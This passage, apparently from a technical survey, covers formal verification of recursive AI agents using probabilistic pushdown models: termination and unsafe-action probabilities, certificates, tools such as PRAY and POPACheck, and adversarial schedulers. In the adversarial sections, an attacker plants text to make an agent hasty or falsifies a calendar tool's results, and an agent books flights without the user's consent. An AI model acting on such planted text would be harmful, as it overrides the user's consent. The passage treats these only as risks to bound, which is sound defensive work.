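The threshold also determines how much an engineer gains by making each frame safer. Suppose the hazard falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. At a splitting probability of 0.40, the share of unsafe runs falls from 4.6% to 0.05%, almost in proportion. At 0.50, the share is the square root of twice the hazard, so it falls only from 14.1% to 1.4%. At 0.60, it falls from 37.7% to 33.4%, and it stays above one third for any hazard greater than zero, because runs that would otherwise go on forever keep opening frames until an unsafe action occurs in one of them.

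Above the threshold, then, reducing delegation or limiting the length of a run matters more than making each frame safer. In their booking example, Koohestani and colleagues note that a pushdown structure doesn't guarantee termination, and they mention retry limits and explicit step limits as additional assumptions that could help establish it.

### Exact verdicts on irrational probabilities

The probabilities in the two-subtask agent's rules have two decimal places, but the result contains √35. Some results can't be written even with roots. One of Etessami and Yannakakis's examples amounts to a task that finishes immediately with probability 1/2, opens five subtasks of the same kind in turn with probability 1/6, and otherwise never returns. Its probability of returning is about 0.5055, a solution of x = x⁵/6 + 1/2 that can't be expressed using square roots, cube roots or higher roots. So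 an algorithm can't always output the exact probability as a fraction or formula.

An algorithm can still decide exactly whether the probability is at most some limit, such as 5%. For the two-subtask agent, it checks whether there are non-negative numbers x and y that satisfy both equations, with y at most 0.05. The true probabilities form the smallest solution, so if any solution has y at most 0.05, the true one does too. This is a question about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and Tarski showed in 1951 that an algorithm can answer all such questions. The algorithm can also approximate the probability as closely as the operator wants by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten checks are enough to place it within 0.001.

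The algorithm's memory use grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, although its running time can be exponential. Etessami and Yannakakis proved the memory bound in 2005, improving on an exponential-time bound in the original work by Esparza and colleagues. A substantially better bound for all models would require progress on the square-root-sum problem, a famous open question.

The square-root-sum problem asks whether a sum of square roots, such as √2 + √5 + √11, is at most a given whole number, such as 7. This example is easy, since the sum is about 6.97. But with many roots, the sum might be so close to the limit that a computer needs a huge number of digits to tell them apart, and nobody has proved that a manageable number is always enough. The problem comes up in geometry, for example in checking whether a route through several points is shorter than a given length. It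 has been a known open question since 1976 whether the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that a polynomial-time algorithm for certain questions about recursive Markov chains would also solve the square-root-sum problem in polynomial time. Which questions these are depends on how much information subtasks return:

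| Kind of agent | Does a task return with probability 1? | Is the probability at most a given limit? | Approximate the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible result per task | Polynomial time | At least as hard as square-root sum | Polynomial time |
| Two or more possible results | At least as hard as square-root sum | At least as hard as square-root sum | At least as hard as square-root sum |
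| A fixed number of task types, each with a fixed number of starting points and results | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| No task opens a second subtask after its first returns | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time, with an exact fraction as the result |

Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis later proved the approximation result for one exit in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012). With two exits, approximation is hard. Even if a model is guaranteed to terminate either with probability 1 or with probability below one in a million, deciding which case holds is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

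The third row is encouraging for agent developers. The questions can be answered in polynomial time even when a task has a large, complicated flow chart, provided there is a small, fixed number of task types and they pass little information in and out. The second row gives the worst case when the number of task types and the amount of information they pass can grow. Polynomial time isn't necessarily fast in practice, and a later section covers the numerical methods that tools use instead of the exact procedure.

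The last row covers agents like the running example but with only one subtask per task. The equation becomes x = 0.59 + 0.40x, so x = 59/60. The agent commits the unsafe action in 1 of 60 runs (1.7%), compared with 4.6% when every split opens two subtasks.

### When a rule puts one probability inside another

An operator may want to know how likely a run is to satisfy a more complicated rule, such as "whenever the user cancels, the agent eventually issues a refund". Esparza and colleagues handle such rules, including all LTL formulas, by combining an automaton for the rule with the pPDA. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether the probability that a run satisfies the rule is at least a given value. Etessami and Yannakakis (2012) also study these rules in *Model checking of recursive probabilistic systems*, and note that the square-root-sum obstacle arises even for simple reachability.

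PCTL, the logic that engineers often use with finite models, also allows one probability condition inside another, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the agent never gets into a situation where the risk of an unsafe action is above 10%". The inner condition depends on what could happen next from each configuration, so you can't determine whether it holds from a single run.

For the two-subtask agent, we can check this rule by hand. The risk passes 10% when the agent is working on a task and at least two R1s are below it on the stack, as in step 2 of the sample run. The random walk of remaining tasks reaches this point in about 21% of runs, so the agent violates the rule.

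No algorithm can decide, for every pPDA and every PCTL formula, whether the pPDA satisfies the formula. Esparza and colleagues credit this result to a 2005 paper by Brázdil, Kučera and Stražovský. A single question about the probability of an unsafe action is still decidable, even if an engineer writes it in PCTL.

Esparza and colleagues also give an algorithm for PCTL formulas whose only thresholds are 0 and 1. For these formulas, a finite automaton can recognize all the configurations that satisfy an inner condition, just as one can recognize the dangerous stacks in saturation, so the algorithm works outwards from the innermost condition. For pPDAs with a single control state, they give an algorithm for general PCTL that allows a small error in the thresholds, but they leave open whether an exact algorithm exists.

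### What Theorem 5.5 adds for agents

All of these results are about pPDAs, whether or not they represent an AI agent. Theorem 5.5 of Koohestani and colleagues connects them to context-free agents, given a fixed description of how the agent's environment behaves. If that description gives probabilities for everything the environment does, a probabilistic pushdown model has the same distribution over abstract traces as the agent. If it leaves some outcomes open, the model is a pushdown MDP, in which something other than chance has to resolve those outcomes.

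The proof sketch starts from a model with finitely many control states and stack symbols, in which each step gives a distribution over finitely many combinations of a new state, a replacement for the top symbol and an action. Such a model is a probabilistic pushdown system, and generating a trace step by step gives the same distribution. But Koohestani and colleagues define the distribution over abstract traces as the one the abstract model produces, so the theorem is true almost by definition. It doesn't show that the model's probabilities match the real agent's.

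To match the agent's probabilities, the model must also preserve how likely each move is. The abstraction in the pushdown theorem only has to preserve which moves are possible. Suppose an agent becomes more likely to book without asking after its third failed search. A model that uses one state for all searches could still have the right set of traces, but its probabilities would be wrong.

Their model also gives the probabilities of the moves for each observation. A pPDA has no observations, so the modeler has to supply the probabilities of the observations as well. For example, if half of all tasks turn out to need two bookings, and the language model splits 80% of these and none of the others, the pPDA splits a task with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. This number is valid only if the share of tasks that need two bookings is the same at every depth.

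Theorem 5.5 identifies the kind of model to which the algorithms of Esparza and colleagues and of Etessami and Yannakakis apply, but it comes with no new algorithm or experiment. Koohestani and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that their booking agent calls `book` without the user's confirmation, but they don't estimate it.

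## How are these probabilities computed reliably, and how large a model can tools handle?

The exact procedure from the previous section can take exponential time, so tools approximate the probabilities numerically. The better tools also prove that the result is correct to within a stated error. For the two-subtask agent, tools solve x = 0.59 + 0.40x², where x is the probability that a task returns.

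### Repeated substitution

The simplest method is value iteration, the repeated substitution starting from 0 that identified the smallest solution in the previous section. The k-th result is the probability that the agent completes its work safely with at most k frames open at once. The fifth and sixth results are 0.877 and 0.898.

An ordinary finite model checker can approximate these probabilities if an engineer limits the model's stack height. With a limit of six frames, the agent finishes safely in 89.8% of runs and commits the unsafe action in 3.2%. The other 7% open a seventh frame, and the check can't determine how they end. Both figures are therefore lower bounds for the agent without a limit, which commits the unsafe action in 4.58% of runs.

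Each step removes roughly a quarter of the remaining error, so it takes 21 steps to get within 0.001 of the solution. Convergence is much slower at the delegation threshold, where an agent without a hazard splits half of its tasks. The equation is then x = ½ + ½x², whose solution is 1. Value iteration needs about 2,000 steps to get within 0.001 of it and about 2 million to get within 0.000001. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (Stewart, Etessami and Yannakakis, 2013) cites this equation as a case of exponentially slow convergence, because each further binary digit of accuracy doubles the number of steps.

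It also shows why a tool can't simply stop when the results hardly change. When two consecutive results differ by only 0.000001, the error is still about 0.0014.

### Newton's method

Newton's method replaces the curve 0.59 + 0.40x² with its tangent at the latest value and solves the resulting linear equation. At 0, the tangent is flat and gives 0.59. At 0.59, the curve has a height of 0.729 and a slope of 0.472, so solving x = 0.729 + 0.472(x − 0.59) gives the next value, 0.854. The next two values are 0.941 and 0.954, so Newton's method takes four steps to reach what value iteration reached in 21. Because the curve bends upwards, its tangents lie below it, so the values never exceed the true solution.

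At the delegation threshold, each Newton step exactly halves the error, so 10 steps bring it below 0.001 and 20 bring it below one in a million. A Newton step takes more computation than a substitution, though, because a model with n unknowns requires solving a system of n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations.

*Computing the Least Fixed Point of Positive Polynomial Systems* (Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger, 2010) proves that Newton's method always converges to the smallest solution once the unknowns that equal zero have been removed. If every unknown influences every other, the method gains at least one correct binary digit per step after an initial phase. When all the unknowns are probabilities and every equation has a positive constant term, this phase lasts at most 2m(n + 1) steps, where m is the number of bits in the numerators and denominators of the coefficients.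 For the two-subtask agent, with n = 1 and m = 7, this guarantees ten correct binary digits after 38 steps, though the method actually has eleven after four.

The computation can be slow when influence runs in only one direction, for example when planning tasks open payment tasks but not the reverse. Esparza and colleagues construct a family of such systems, with n equations each, in which each correct digit takes more than 2^(n−1) steps. For ten equations, this is over 512 steps per digit.

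Small errors can grow as they pass from one group of tasks to the next. At the delegation threshold, a hazard of 0.0001 makes 1.4% of runs unsafe. An error of 0.0001 in a payment task's return probability can have a similar effect on a planning task at its threshold. Each further level of this kind roughly halves the number of correct digits, so probabilities at the lowest level must be computed to far more digits than the engineer wants at the top.

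The 2010 results left open how long the initial phase can last in such layered systems, and Stewart and colleagues supply a bound. They analyse a version of the method that solves one group of mutually dependent unknowns at a time, starting with the groups that depend on no others. It rounds intermediate results because the exact fractions can become exponentially long. The running time is polynomial in the size of the system and the number of digits, apart from a factor that grows exponentially with the number of groups in the longest dependency chain. That factor should stay small for an agent whose task types form only two or three layers.

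### Why a lower bound is not enough

A proof that the risk is at least 3.2% is little help to an operator who wants it to be at most 5%, because the risk could still be 10%.

For the two-subtask agent, we can get around this by using a lower bound on the probability of a safe run. If at least 95.4% of runs finish safely, at most 4.6% are unsafe. But this argument counts every other outcome as unsafe, so if users abandoned one trip in ten, the bound could never fall below 10%, however careful the agent was.

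Lower bounds also can't show that a task sometimes fails to return. If the latest value is 0.97, the true probability might still be 1.

Esparza and colleagues derive an upper bound from Newton's method by adding a multiple of the last change to the latest value. For the two-subtask agent, this gives 0.9549 after five steps. But the multiple grows exponentially with the number of equations. With 50 equations and a smallest coefficient of 0.01, the last change would have to be below 10^−100 for the bound to be useful.

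### Proving an upper bound by substitution

A certificate avoids these problems. For the two-subtask agent, it is any number v for which 0.59 + 0.40v² is at most v. Any such v is an upper bound on x because value iteration can't exceed it. Substituting a value of at most v gives at most 0.59 + 0.40v², which is at most v.

Substituting v = 0.955 gives 0.59 + 0.40 × 0.955² = 0.95481. This is less than 0.955, so x is at most 0.955. The number 0.954 fails the test because substituting it gives about 0.95405, which is greater than 0.954.

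The probability of an unsafe action satisfies y = 0.01 + 0.40(y + xy), which rearranges to y = 0.01/(0.60 − 0.40x). Since y grows with x, and x is at most 0.955, y is at most 0.01/(0.60 − 0.382), which is less than 0.0459. A reader can check both bounds by substituting 0.955 for x and 0.0459 for y in the right-hand sides of the two equations. The results, 0.95481 and 0.04589, are smaller than the values substituted.

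A crude certificate is sometimes enough. The number 1 also satisfies the test for x and gives a risk of at most 0.01/0.20, or 5%, so an operator whose limit is 5% doesn't need a numerical method.

The same principle applies to every pPDA, with one number for each unknown. Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, recommend certificates because model checkers are complicated and may contain bugs. A program that checks certificates only has to multiply, add and compare fractions, so it is much easier to get right. If the checker accepts a certificate, the bound holds for the model even if the program that found the certificate is faulty.

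Certificates for lower bounds need an additional condition, because a number can give a larger one when substituted and still be far above x, as 2 does (0.59 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.19). Winkler and Katoen therefore pair the lower bound with an upper bound that gives a strictly smaller number when substituted. The pair 0.954 and 0.955 qualifies, so the agent's risk lies between 4.5% and 4.6%.

### Finding a certificate by guessing

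Optimistic value iteration finds certificates by trial and error. It improves a lower bound until its values change little, adds a small margin, and tests whether the result is a certificate. If the test fails, it improves the bound further and tries again.

Suppose we want x to within 0.01. After nine substitutions, the change per step is below 0.01 and the lower bound is 0.931. We guess 0.941 as an upper bound, but this fails because substituting it gives a larger number, 0.944. We continue until the change per step is below 0.001. After 17 substitutions, it is, and the lower bound is 0.9516. The guess 0.9616 then succeeds because substituting it gives a smaller number, 0.9599. This proves that x is between 0.9516 and 0.9616.

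Choosing the margins is harder with many unknowns, because the valid upper bounds may form a thin strip that adding the same amount to every value can miss. Winkler and Katoen estimate how strongly an error in each unknown affects the others and set the margins in matching proportions, given by an eigenvector of the matrix of partial derivatives. They prove that this method eventually finds a certificate if the system has one other than its exact solution.

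Computers usually round decimal numbers, so a guess that fails the test can appear to pass. The algorithm therefore repeats the final test with exact fractions after making its guesses with fast, rounded arithmetic.

### When no certificate exists

For x = ½ + ½x², a certificate v must satisfy ½ + ½v² ≤ v, which is equivalent to (v − 1)² ≤ 0 and holds only for v = 1. A method that guesses slightly above the solution therefore always fails. The solution here is rational, but in other systems that leave no margin it may be irrational, and then no fraction can serve as a certificate.

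Winkler and Katoen prove that certificates exist arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if the runs that finish take a finite number of steps on average, even if other runs never finish. For example, an agent that splits 60% of its tasks and has no hazard finishes with probability 2/3, and 0.7 is a valid certificate because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.694, which is less than 0.7. This proves that at least 30% of runs never finish.

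At the threshold, the average is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Even a small hazard restores the guarantee. For example, if the agent splits half of its tasks and has a hazard of 0.01, the equation is x = 0.49 + 0.50x², and 0.86 passes the test.

Running times can have certificates too. Take the agent that splits 40% of its tasks, finishes the other 60% and has no hazard. Suppose someone claims that, on average, clearing an active task W from the stack takes at most 9 moves, a waiting R1 at most 11 and an R2 at most 1. To check this, we use 1 as an upper bound on every return probability and look at one move at a time:

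| Top of stack | Claimed average | One move plus the claimed averages for what follows |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 + 0.40 × (9 + 11) = 9 |
| R1 | 11 | 1 + 9 + 1 = 11 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 |

Each result on the right is at most the claimed value, so the claims are correct. They also imply that the agent finishes with probability 1, because an agent that sometimes ran forever would have an infinite average running time. Winkler and Katoen prove that such a certificate exists for a pPDA exactly when its average running time is finite. To use one for the original two-subtask agent, the modeler would first have to let the unsafe action close all open frames, because an unsafe run in that agent never empties its stack.

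A certificate can still be too long to write down. The number of digits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the average running time, but also depends on the smallest return probability. If a task succeeds only when a million subtasks all succeed, each with probability ½, the smallest return probability is 2^(−1,000,000).

### PReMo and PRAY

PReMo, a 2007 tool by Wojtczak and Etessami, analyses recursive Markov chains with iterative methods like those above. According to Winkler and Katoen, it computes lower bounds but not upper bounds or certificates.

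The prototype tool PRAY produces certified upper bounds. It accepts either a list of equations or a recursive program in a Java-like syntax, which it translates into a pPDA. It divides the equations into groups of mutually dependent unknowns, runs optimistic value iteration on each group and checks the result with exact fractions.

One test program evaluates a random tree of "and" and "or" nodes, like the one Brázdil and colleagues use to illustrate return values. PRAY took 19 milliseconds to certify that the program returns true with probability at most 382/657 (about 0.58) and false with probability at most 391/933 (about 0.42). Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, took 15 seconds to find a certificate for the same program.

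Winkler and Katoen tested PRAY and Z3 on 20 programs and eight systems of equations, with a time limit of ten minutes and a precision of 0.001. PRAY found certificates for 16 of the programs and all eight systems. Z3 found them for 18 programs but only three systems, and for those three it found only the trivial bound of 1. The largest program had 26,367 unknowns and took PRAY about 100 seconds. PRAY handled groups of up to 8,072 mutually dependent unknowns.

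Three of PRAY's four failures were on larger programs, and most such failures occurred when converting rounded numbers to exact fractions. The fourth was on a random walk that moves up and down with equal probability, which puts it exactly at its threshold. PRAY succeeded when the probability was 0.499 or 0.501 instead of 0.5. Winkler and Katoen therefore expect missing certificates to be a problem only rarely in practice. This seems reasonable, since probabilities estimated from data will rarely put a model exactly at the threshold.

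The equations can have one unknown for each combination of two control states and a stack symbol. The largest program had 3,341 states and 1,036 symbols, which makes more than 11 billion combinations, but only 26,367 of them appeared in the equations. A developer therefore can't judge whether an agent is too large for the tools by multiplying the numbers of states and symbols.

### POPACheck, from program to verdict

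PReMo and PRAY calculate return probabilities, but they don't check rules written in a temporal logic. Pontiggia and colleagues present POPACheck (2025) as the first full model checker for pPDAs. It checks LTL formulas and a fragment of POTL, the logic for nested calls and exceptions.

The user writes the model in MiniProb, a small programming language with whole-number variables, fixed-size arrays, random assignments and functions that can call themselves. In a few lines, the user could model the two-subtask agent as a function that draws a random number and then returns, calls itself twice or enters an endless loop that represents the unsafe state. POPACheck translates the program into a pPDA whose states hold the values of the variables.

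The tool then calculates the return probabilities. The later steps depend on whether a frame can stay on the stack forever, so showing that the return probability is close to 1 isn't enough. The tool first looks for an upper bound below 1 on this probability. In the two-subtask agent, 0.955 is such a bound, so a frame may never return. If the tool finds no such bound, it tries to prove that the average running time is finite, which means that the frame returns with probability 1. If this also fails, as it would for the agent at its threshold, the analysis ends without a verdict.

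The tool uses the results to build the support chain, a finite Markov chain that follows only the frames that never return. The chain treats each completed subtask as a single move, however much delegation happened inside it. This reduces infinitely many possible stacks to a finite model without changing the probabilities of the runs.

In the two-subtask agent, a task can fail to return in three ways: it commits the unsafe action itself (22% of cases), its first subtask never returns (40%), or its first subtask returns but its second doesn't (38%). The same percentages apply to any subtask that never returns. So only about one in five unsafe actions happens in the user's original task, and on average 3.6 callers are waiting when one occurs. Testing the agent only on tasks simple enough to need no delegation would miss most of the risk.

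In the last step, POPACheck translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the support chain. Such automata are often non-deterministic, so summing the probabilities of their paths could count the same run more than once. Many checkers, including PRISM and Storm, avoid this by making the automaton deterministic, which can enlarge it exponentially. POPACheck instead builds automata in which no sequence is acceptable from two different states, so no run is counted twice. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata*, Pontiggia and colleagues prove that this approach can decide whether a formula holds with probability 1 in time single exponential in the formula's length. The fastest known method for CaRet formulas takes double exponential time.

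If the rule doesn't hold with probability 1, POPACheck calculates how likely it is to hold. This requires a second, much larger set of equations for the combined model, and the tool again uses optimistic value iteration to bound their solutions.

### What POPACheck can handle

Pontiggia and colleagues tested POPACheck on three programs and 16 formulas, with a time limit of one hour. The programs were the café game with Alice and Bob, a game of tic-tac-toe in which each player simulates the other's future turns, and a virus outbreak in which each open procedure represents an infected person. The table shows only the work needed to compute the return probabilities. Its last three columns exclude equations that the tool can solve by substituting values it already has.

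| Program | States | Equations | Largest group of mutually dependent equations | Upper bounds with Z3 | Upper bounds with optimistic value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café game | 311 | 1,230 | 52 | More than an hour | 0.03 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1,780 | 3,443 | 36 | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |
| Virus outbreak | 427 | 21,211 | 5,960 | More than an hour | 0.38 s |

Z3 timed out on a model whose largest group had only 52 equations, so the general algorithms for polynomial inequalities are a poor choice here, even though they always succeed in theory. The specialised method handled a group more than a hundred times as large in under half a second.

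POPACheck is slower at the later step of calculating the probability that a formula holds, which often produced hundreds of thousands of equations. For two formulas about the virus outbreak, it established that neither holds with probability 1 but ran out of time calculating how likely they are. Pontiggia and colleagues put the tool's limit at a few million equations. They didn't compare it with PReMo or PRAY, because those tools calculate only return probabilities, which never took POPACheck more than a second.

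For an agent, the model's size will depend mostly on how much data the program keeps. Each extra bit in a global variable can double the number of states. A budget stored as one of 16 levels could make the model 16 times as large, and a budget in dollars and cents would make it too large to handle. Pontiggia and colleagues examined this growth with a randomized binary search, varying the array from one to seven elements and each element from one to four bits, which is very little data by the standards of ordinary software.

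None of the programs in the PRAY and POPACheck experiments is a language-model agent. The closest is the café game, whose two players reason about each other but follow a few fixed lines of code. Judging by the size of its test programs, PRAY could probably handle an agent with a few dozen task types and a handful of return values easily. POPACheck would be the better choice for a rule that matches calls with returns, such as the one about closing connections, as long as the formula is short.

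## What if some outcomes are chosen by an adversary rather than drawn at random?

The calculations so far need a probability for each of the agent's moves, and sometimes nobody has one. A booking tool may be undocumented, or an attacker may be able to write the web pages that the agent reads. A pushdown MDP assigns no probabilities to such moves, so an operator can ask for the highest probability of an unsafe action over every possible way of choosing them. Algorithms can answer important forms of this question if each subtask can return in only one way, but no algorithm can answer it in general if subtasks can return different results.

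### Pushdown MDPs and who makes the choices

A pushdown MDP is a pPDA in which some combinations of control state and top stack symbol have several probability distributions instead of one. A scheduler picks a distribution, and the next move is then drawn at random from it. In *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, Etessami and Yannakakis study the equivalent recursive MDP, a recursive Markov chain in which a player chooses the next arrow at some nodes.

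The most general kind of scheduler can base each choice on the whole history of the run and the whole stack, and can randomize its choices. The "highest" unsafe probability is the smallest number that no scheduler exceeds. Sometimes no scheduler reaches this number, but some come arbitrarily close.

As in a finite MDP, the scheduler can represent a tool with unknown behaviour, an attacker who writes tool output, or the agent's own policy. If it represents the agent's policy, the operator may want the lowest risk as well as the highest, to find out how safe the best policy would be.

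Leaving too many choices to the scheduler makes the answer useless. If the scheduler controls everything the language model does in the two-subtask agent, it picks the unsafe action on the first move, and the risk is 100%. Without random moves, the highest probability is always 0 or 1, so it only shows whether the unsafe action can happen, which saturation already determines.

### The worst frame for the two-subtask agent

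Suppose an attacker can plant text that makes the agent hasty. A hasty agent settles more tasks directly and delegates less, but it is more likely to book without consent. The attacker chooses between two kinds of frame every time a task opens:

| Frame | Finishes | Splits | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Hasty | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

It isn't obvious which is worse. The hasty frame has three times the hazard, but the agent opens fewer frames.

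Both frames have a hazard, so endless runs again have probability 0, whatever the attacker does. Every other run either returns or ends in the unsafe action. The highest unsafe probability is therefore 1 minus the lowest probability x that a task returns, where

x = min(0.59 + 0.40x², 0.77 + 0.20x²)

The smallest solution is about 0.9508, where the second expression gives the minimum. The hasty frame leads to an unsafe action in about 4.92% of runs, compared with 4.58% for the standard frame.

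The difference is small because the hasty frame has two effects that nearly cancel. It adds 2 percentage points of immediate hazard, but it also avoids a split in 20% of cases. A split ends in an unsafe action about 9.6% of the time, so avoiding those splits removes about 1.9 points.

Value iteration starting from 0 initially selects the wrong frame here. The standard frame gives the smaller result in the first 15 substitutions, because an agent that delegates more is less likely to finish with only a few frames open. The hasty frame gives the smaller result from the 16th substitution on, so a tool that stopped earlier would report the wrong attack.

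A certificate can show that no scheduler makes the risk exceed 5%. If each subtask is unsafe with probability at most 0.05, a split is unsafe with probability at most 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The standard frame then has a risk of at most 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.0975 = 0.049, and the hasty frame has a risk of at most 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.0975 = 0.0495. Neither exceeds 0.05, so the bound carries over from each depth of nesting to the next.

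### Why one fixed choice is enough

The attacker could also vary the choice during a run, but this doesn't help:

| Attacker's rule | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Always the standard frame | 4.58% |
| Hasty for the original task, standard for all subtasks | 4.79% |
| A fair coin flip for every frame | 4.83% |
| Standard for the original task, hasty for all subtasks | 4.84% |
| Always the hasty frame | 4.92% |

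If a subtask has only one exit, its caller continues in the same way whatever happened inside it. So the attacker wants the top frame to return as rarely as possible, whatever tasks are below it on the stack, and faces the same problem in every new frame.

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that in every one-exit recursive MDP, an optimal scheduler can make one fixed choice at each node, ignoring the history and the stack. They call such a strategy stackless and memoryless. The result holds whether the scheduler maximizes or minimizes the probability of termination.

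A scheduler that minimizes returns, as the attacker does, can take any option that gives the minimum in the solved equations. For an operator who wants many returns, taking any option that gives the maximum can fail. Suppose a task can either return immediately or open one subtask of the same kind and return after it. The equation is x = max(1, x), and both options have the value 1 at the solution, but an agent that always takes the second option opens subtasks forever and never returns.

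With one exit, a scheduler doesn't make the calculations much harder in theory. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the best or worst termination probability is 1. Comparing that probability with a threshold other than 1 takes at most polynomial memory and is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, as in the purely random case. Etessami and Yannakakis report that they and Alistair Stewart later found polynomial-time algorithms for approximating the probability.

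These results concern termination and can fail for the probability of reaching an unsafe state, as in this example adapted from Etessami and Yannakakis. The attacker decides whether each task returns or opens a subtask. Whenever a subtask returns, its caller books without consent with probability ½ and otherwise returns too. If the attacker opens ten nested subtasks and then lets them return, the unsafe booking happens with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. More nesting brings the probability closer to 1, but no scheduler reaches 1. An attacker who always makes the same choice never causes the booking, because if tasks always return, there is no caller to make it, and if they always open a subtask, no subtask ever returns.

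The two-subtask agent avoids this problem because its endless runs have probability 0. Lowering the probability of a return is therefore the same as raising the probability of an unsafe action.

### Opponents and costs

If the agent's policy tries to keep the risk low while an attacker tries to raise it, the model is a recursive simple stochastic game. Suppose the agent can also handle a task entirely by itself, with a 4% risk and no delegation. The equation becomes

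x = max(0.96, min(0.59 + 0.40x², 0.77 + 0.20x²))

Its solution is 0.96, so the agent does best by never letting the attacker choose a frame. With one exit, both players again have optimal strategies that ignore the stack. But deciding whether the agent can guarantee termination with probability 1 is now at least as hard as a well-known open problem about finite games.

In these games, the players take turns and see each other's moves. *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2008) studies games where they move simultaneously. For example, an agent might have to pick one of two websites while an attacker picks which one to tamper with. A predictable agent would always lose, so the players need to choose randomly, but with one exit their choices still don't need to depend on the stack. The player who wants termination may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the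 best value.

Expected costs can be easier to calculate than probabilities. If an agent has no hazard and the adversary chooses whether each task splits with probability 0.40 or 0.20, the highest average number of frames, N, satisfies N = max(1 + 0.40 × 2N, 1 + 0.20 × 2N), so N is 5. The equation contains no products of unknowns because the costs of two subtasks are added. For one-exit models with positive costs or rewards, Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis (2019), in *Recursive stochastic games with positive rewards*, give polynomial-time algorithms that compute the exact optimum, which is always either rational or infinite.

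### When the worst answer depends on who is waiting

Now suppose a subtask checks the user's calendar and returns success if the user is free on a certain date and failure if not. An attacker controls the calendar tool and can produce either result. In half of all runs, the task that uses this check books a new flight if the user is free, and in the other half, it cancels an existing flight if the user is busy.

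| Waiting caller | Risk after success | Risk after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Booking task | 10% | 2% |
| Cancelling task | 2% | 20% |

An attacker who knows which caller is waiting returns success to the booking task and failure to the cancelling task, which makes the average risk 15%. An attacker who must give the same answer every time can reach at most 11%, by always returning failure.

This example is still easy to analyse because the modeler can use two versions of the calendar subtask, one for each caller, each with its own worst answer. This approach stops working when the effect of an answer depends on a long chain of callers.

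For example, a planning task might sit between the booking task and the check. It passes on the result it receives with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1. If the check returns success, the risk is now 9.2%, and if it returns failure, the risk is 2.8%. With two planning tasks in between, the risks are 8.56% and 3.44%, and each additional planning task changes them again. An attacker who must weigh these risks against another may need a different choice at every depth, so a fixed number of versions isn't enough.

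### What no algorithm can decide

Etessami and Yannakakis use chains of this kind to show that the general problem is undecidable. For example, an agent might have several kinds of planning task, each of which changes results with its own fixed probabilities. The scheduler chooses which kind to open, then which kind to open inside it, and so on until it stops. The frames then return one by one, and each changes the result it receives from the frame above.

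The scheduler has in effect written a word on the stack, and the returns process it in reverse. They behave like a probabilistic finite automaton, which moves to a random next state after each letter. Researchers had already shown that no algorithm can always decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. An algorithm for recursive MDPs with several exits would solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists.

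The exact scope of the results differs with the question:

| Question | Number of exits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the highest probability of a given exit equal to 1, or is it below ε? | Bounded by a constant that depends on ε | Undecidable for every fixed ε above 0 |
| Is the lowest probability of a given exit below r? | At most 47 | Undecidable for every fixed r between 0 and 1 |
| Is the lowest probability of a given exit equal to 1? | At most 47 | Undecidable |
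| Can the scheduler make a certain fixed temporal rule hold with probability 1? | 1 | Undecidable |

The first row matters most for safety. If an unsafe action closes all open tasks through a special exit, the operator needs to know the highest probability of that exit. No algorithm can always distinguish a worst case in which harm is certain from one in which the risk is below 1%, so this probability can't be approximated in general either. The proofs for the lowest probability don't rule out approximating it.

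An agent whose subtasks report success or failure has at least two exits, so the one-exit algorithms don't cover it. The undecidability theorem is about models with up to 47 exits, so it leaves open whether the problem is undecidable with only two. But the number of exits can grow quickly, because each control state in which a subtask can return counts as one. For example, if the control state records one of two results, four budget levels and six stages of a plan, there can be 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 exits.

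Merging the exits doesn't avoid the problem if the operator also wants to check a rule about the log, as the last row of the table shows. In the proof, each subtask writes its result to the log and then returns through a single exit. The scheduler picks how the caller continues, and the rule requires this choice to match the logged result. The rule thus restores the information that the single exit removed. In practice, combining an agent with the automaton for a rule has a similar effect, because a subtask can then return with the automaton in different states.

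Theorem 5.5 of Koohestani and colleagues turns a context-free agent with unspecified outcomes into a pushdown MDP. This gives the operator's question an exact meaning, but a tool may not be able to answer it. The undecidability results rule out a method that works for all such agents, though some of them may still be possible to analyse.

### Four ways around the problem

An engineer can change the model or accept a weaker answer. For the calendar example, the options give the following results:

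| Method | Calculated risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use measured probabilities for the tool, here 90% success | 6.5% | Says nothing about a tool that starts to behave differently |
| Limit the depth and use a finite MDP | 15% | The model can become very large |
| Assume that the attacker can't see the stack | 11% | Too low if the attacker can guess the caller |
| Maximize the probability of each exit separately | 17% | Can be far too high |

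#### Fixing the policy

If every choice has a fixed probability, the model is a pPDA, and the methods of the previous two sections apply for any number of exits. Fixed probabilities are a reasonable assumption for the agent's own policy, which the operator can observe and keep unchanged, but less so for an attacker, who can change tactics after the operator has measured them.

#### Limiting the depth

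A depth limit turns the model into a finite MDP whose size grows exponentially with the limit. The MDP's optimal probabilities are rational numbers, and an algorithm can compute them in time polynomial in the MDP's size.

A finite model can also give an upper bound for an agent with no limit on open frames if it counts every run that exceeds the model's own limit as unsafe. For the two-subtask agent with the choice of frames, a limit of six open frames gives a bound of 10.2% and a limit of 15 gives 5.0%, compared with a true worst case of 4.92%.

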